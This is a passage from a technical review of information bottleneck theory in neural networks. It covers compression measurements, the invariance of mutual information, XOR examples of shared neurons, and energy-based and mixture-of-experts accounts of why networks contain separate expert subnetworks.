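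Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the neurons during both training and use so that mutual information could change. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, it did fall during training, because inputs from the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them. The earlier estimates had also been tracking this clustering. When they constrained the weights to keep the neurons from saturating, the clustering and the compression largely disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They also built a two-neuron example that compresses with leaky ReLU, which never saturates, so Saxe and colleagues had overstated the role of saturation.

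Noise makes the quantity meaningful, but it is still hard to measure because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Even for the tiny 2017 network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result. Binning fails in larger networks for a related reason. In an image classifier, the estimate stayed close to its maximum throughout training, even with two bins per neuron, because nearly every image produced its own combination of bins.

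### Compression in larger and newer models

Researchers have continued to report compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists one study that found it in networks with ReLU when the inputs contained irrelevant information, and another that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, base their version of the bottleneck on synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. In small networks with five activation functions, the standard estimate showed compression only with tanh, while theirs showed it with all five. Their version may describe learning better, but it does not show that the 2017 claim was right, because that claim concerned a different quantity. Westphal and colleagues also rely on binning.

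In the largest test so far, *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed three OLMo2 language models through pretraining. They scaled each activation vector to length one, measured how close it lay to each of a set of random directions, and turned these similarities into probabilities, which works like binning with soft edges. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights first gained information about the next tokens and then slowly compressed information about the preceding ones. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but compressed little afterwards.

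Across 47 open models, the ratio $I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z)$ had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, which makes compression hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of small tanh networks. But Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy of the activations, and by Goldfeld and colleagues' argument, the estimate probably reflects how tightly the activations cluster. A correlation also cannot show that compression improves performance. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) cites this causal ambiguity as a reason not to explain generalisation by the bottleneck. Conklin and colleagues also average over all layers and deliberately study the model as a whole. This is the main limitation for identifying expert subnetworks, since a model could compress its input perfectly and still use every neuron for every task.

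### Why equal information can hide different parts

Mutual information does not change when someone rewrites a representation in a reversible way:

$$I(X;Z) = I(X;\psi(Z)) \quad \text{for any invertible } \psi$$

In the earlier example of two-neuron layers, the layer with $a$ and $b$ in separate neurons carries the same information as the rotated and skewed versions. The bottleneck objective therefore has the same value for all three, so it cannot be used to choose the units of a split.

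Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby regard this invariance as a strength, since it lets them compare networks with different designs. They treat each layer as a single variable and conclude that attempts to interpret single neurons in such networks "can be meaningless". IBCircuit avoids the problem by fixing its units in advance, as heads or edges. Noise inside the network would distinguish some representations that otherwise tie, but the choice of units would then depend on the kind of noise. Noise of equal strength in every direction would still not distinguish the layer with separate neurons from the rotated one.

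Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard a computation is. When the input fully determines the answer, the best representation for any $\beta$ above 1 is the answer itself. Copying one bit and computing the parity of 16 bits both have a one-bit answer, so the bottleneck gives them the same score. Yet Michaud and colleagues' networks could not learn 16-bit parity on its own. Description length in VPD is closer to what we need to find experts, because it accounts for the mechanism that computes the answer.

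Two tasks can also look completely separate in terms of information and still share a part. For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent random bits, and suppose one task is to output $a \oplus b$ and the other $b \oplus c$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a \oplus b$ | $b \oplus c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
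| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each carries one bit. Every combination of outputs appears exactly twice, so the outputs are independent. The best compressed representation for both tasks has two bits, one per task, with zero mutual information between them, so the tasks are completely separate by this measure.

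But both computations use $b$. If one neuron holds $b$ and a researcher sets it to zero, the network outputs $a$ and $c$, and each answer is wrong half the time. Any expert for either task therefore needs that neuron. Measuring the information between $b$ and each output would not reveal this dependence either, because $b$ alone provides no information about $a \oplus b$. Westphal and colleagues use exclusive or to introduce synergy for this reason. A measure of synergy could show that both tasks depend on $b$, but not whether they use the same neuron for it.

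Suppose a second network has two neurons that each hold a copy of $b$, one for each task. It can be divided into two experts that share no neurons, while the network with a single $b$ neuron cannot. Both networks give the same outputs, and their hidden layers carry the same three bits about the input, so we cannot determine which network has separate experts from the information in whole layers alone.

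The reverse mismatch is also possible. In the network with two copies of X, neurons A and B carry exactly the same information, but either can perform the task without the other.

### What makes separate neurons worthwhile

If information does not determine whether neurons separate, energy use might. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) studies networks that have to store several variables using activations that are never negative and as small as possible. Take two uncorrelated variables that each average zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that stores their sum needs an added constant to keep its activation from going negative, and this constant adds its square to the average energy. If both variables can be −1 at once, the constant must be 2, which adds 4. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, which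 adds 2 in total, so they use less energy. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1 and uses less energy than separate neurons.

Whether neurons separate therefore depends mainly on whether the variables can reach their extremes together, rather than on whether they are statistically independent. In one experiment, removing a single data point at a corner of the range turned separate neurons into mixed ones. A standard measure of dependence did not predict which datasets would produce separate neurons. In a network that had to report two facts about an image, the neurons separated only when training included the energy costs and kept activations from being negative.

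This explains the separation of neurons better than the bottleneck does, but it concerns how a network stores variables, not how it computes them. A network could store $a \oplus b$ and $b \oplus c$ in separate neurons and still compute both from a single copy of $b$.

Information limits can produce specialists when the experts already exist as separate blocks. Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, trained a selector that sends each input to one of several experts, using the objective

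$$\max \; \big(\mathbb{E}[U] - c_1\, I(M;X) - c_2\, I(Y;X|M)\big)$$

where $U$ is the reward for a good output, $M$ is the chosen expert and $Y$ is that expert's output. The other two terms penalise the information that the selector and the experts use, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly. Suppose four equally likely inputs each need a different answer. Always choosing the right answer takes two bits, so an expert limited to one bit cannot handle all four. But the selector can use one bit to split the inputs into two pairs, and each expert can use one bit to tell its pair apart. Specialisation then pays off for a clear reason.

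However, Hihn and Braun gave each expert its own parameters from the start, so their result explains how experts divide the work but doesn't explain why a shared network would contain them. The same is true of mixture-of-experts models trained to maximise the mutual information between experts and tokens, as in ModuleFormer, or between experts and tasks, as in *Mod-Squad* (2022). *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) also uses mutual information to analyse routers. None of these objectives requires the experts to work alone.

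The bottleneck is therefore useful as a penalty once a researcher has chosen a task and decided what counts as a part. IBCircuit is modest evidence that it can work well as one. The bottleneck does not explain why experts would exist in an ordinary network, because it gives the same score whether two tasks share a neuron or use separate ones.
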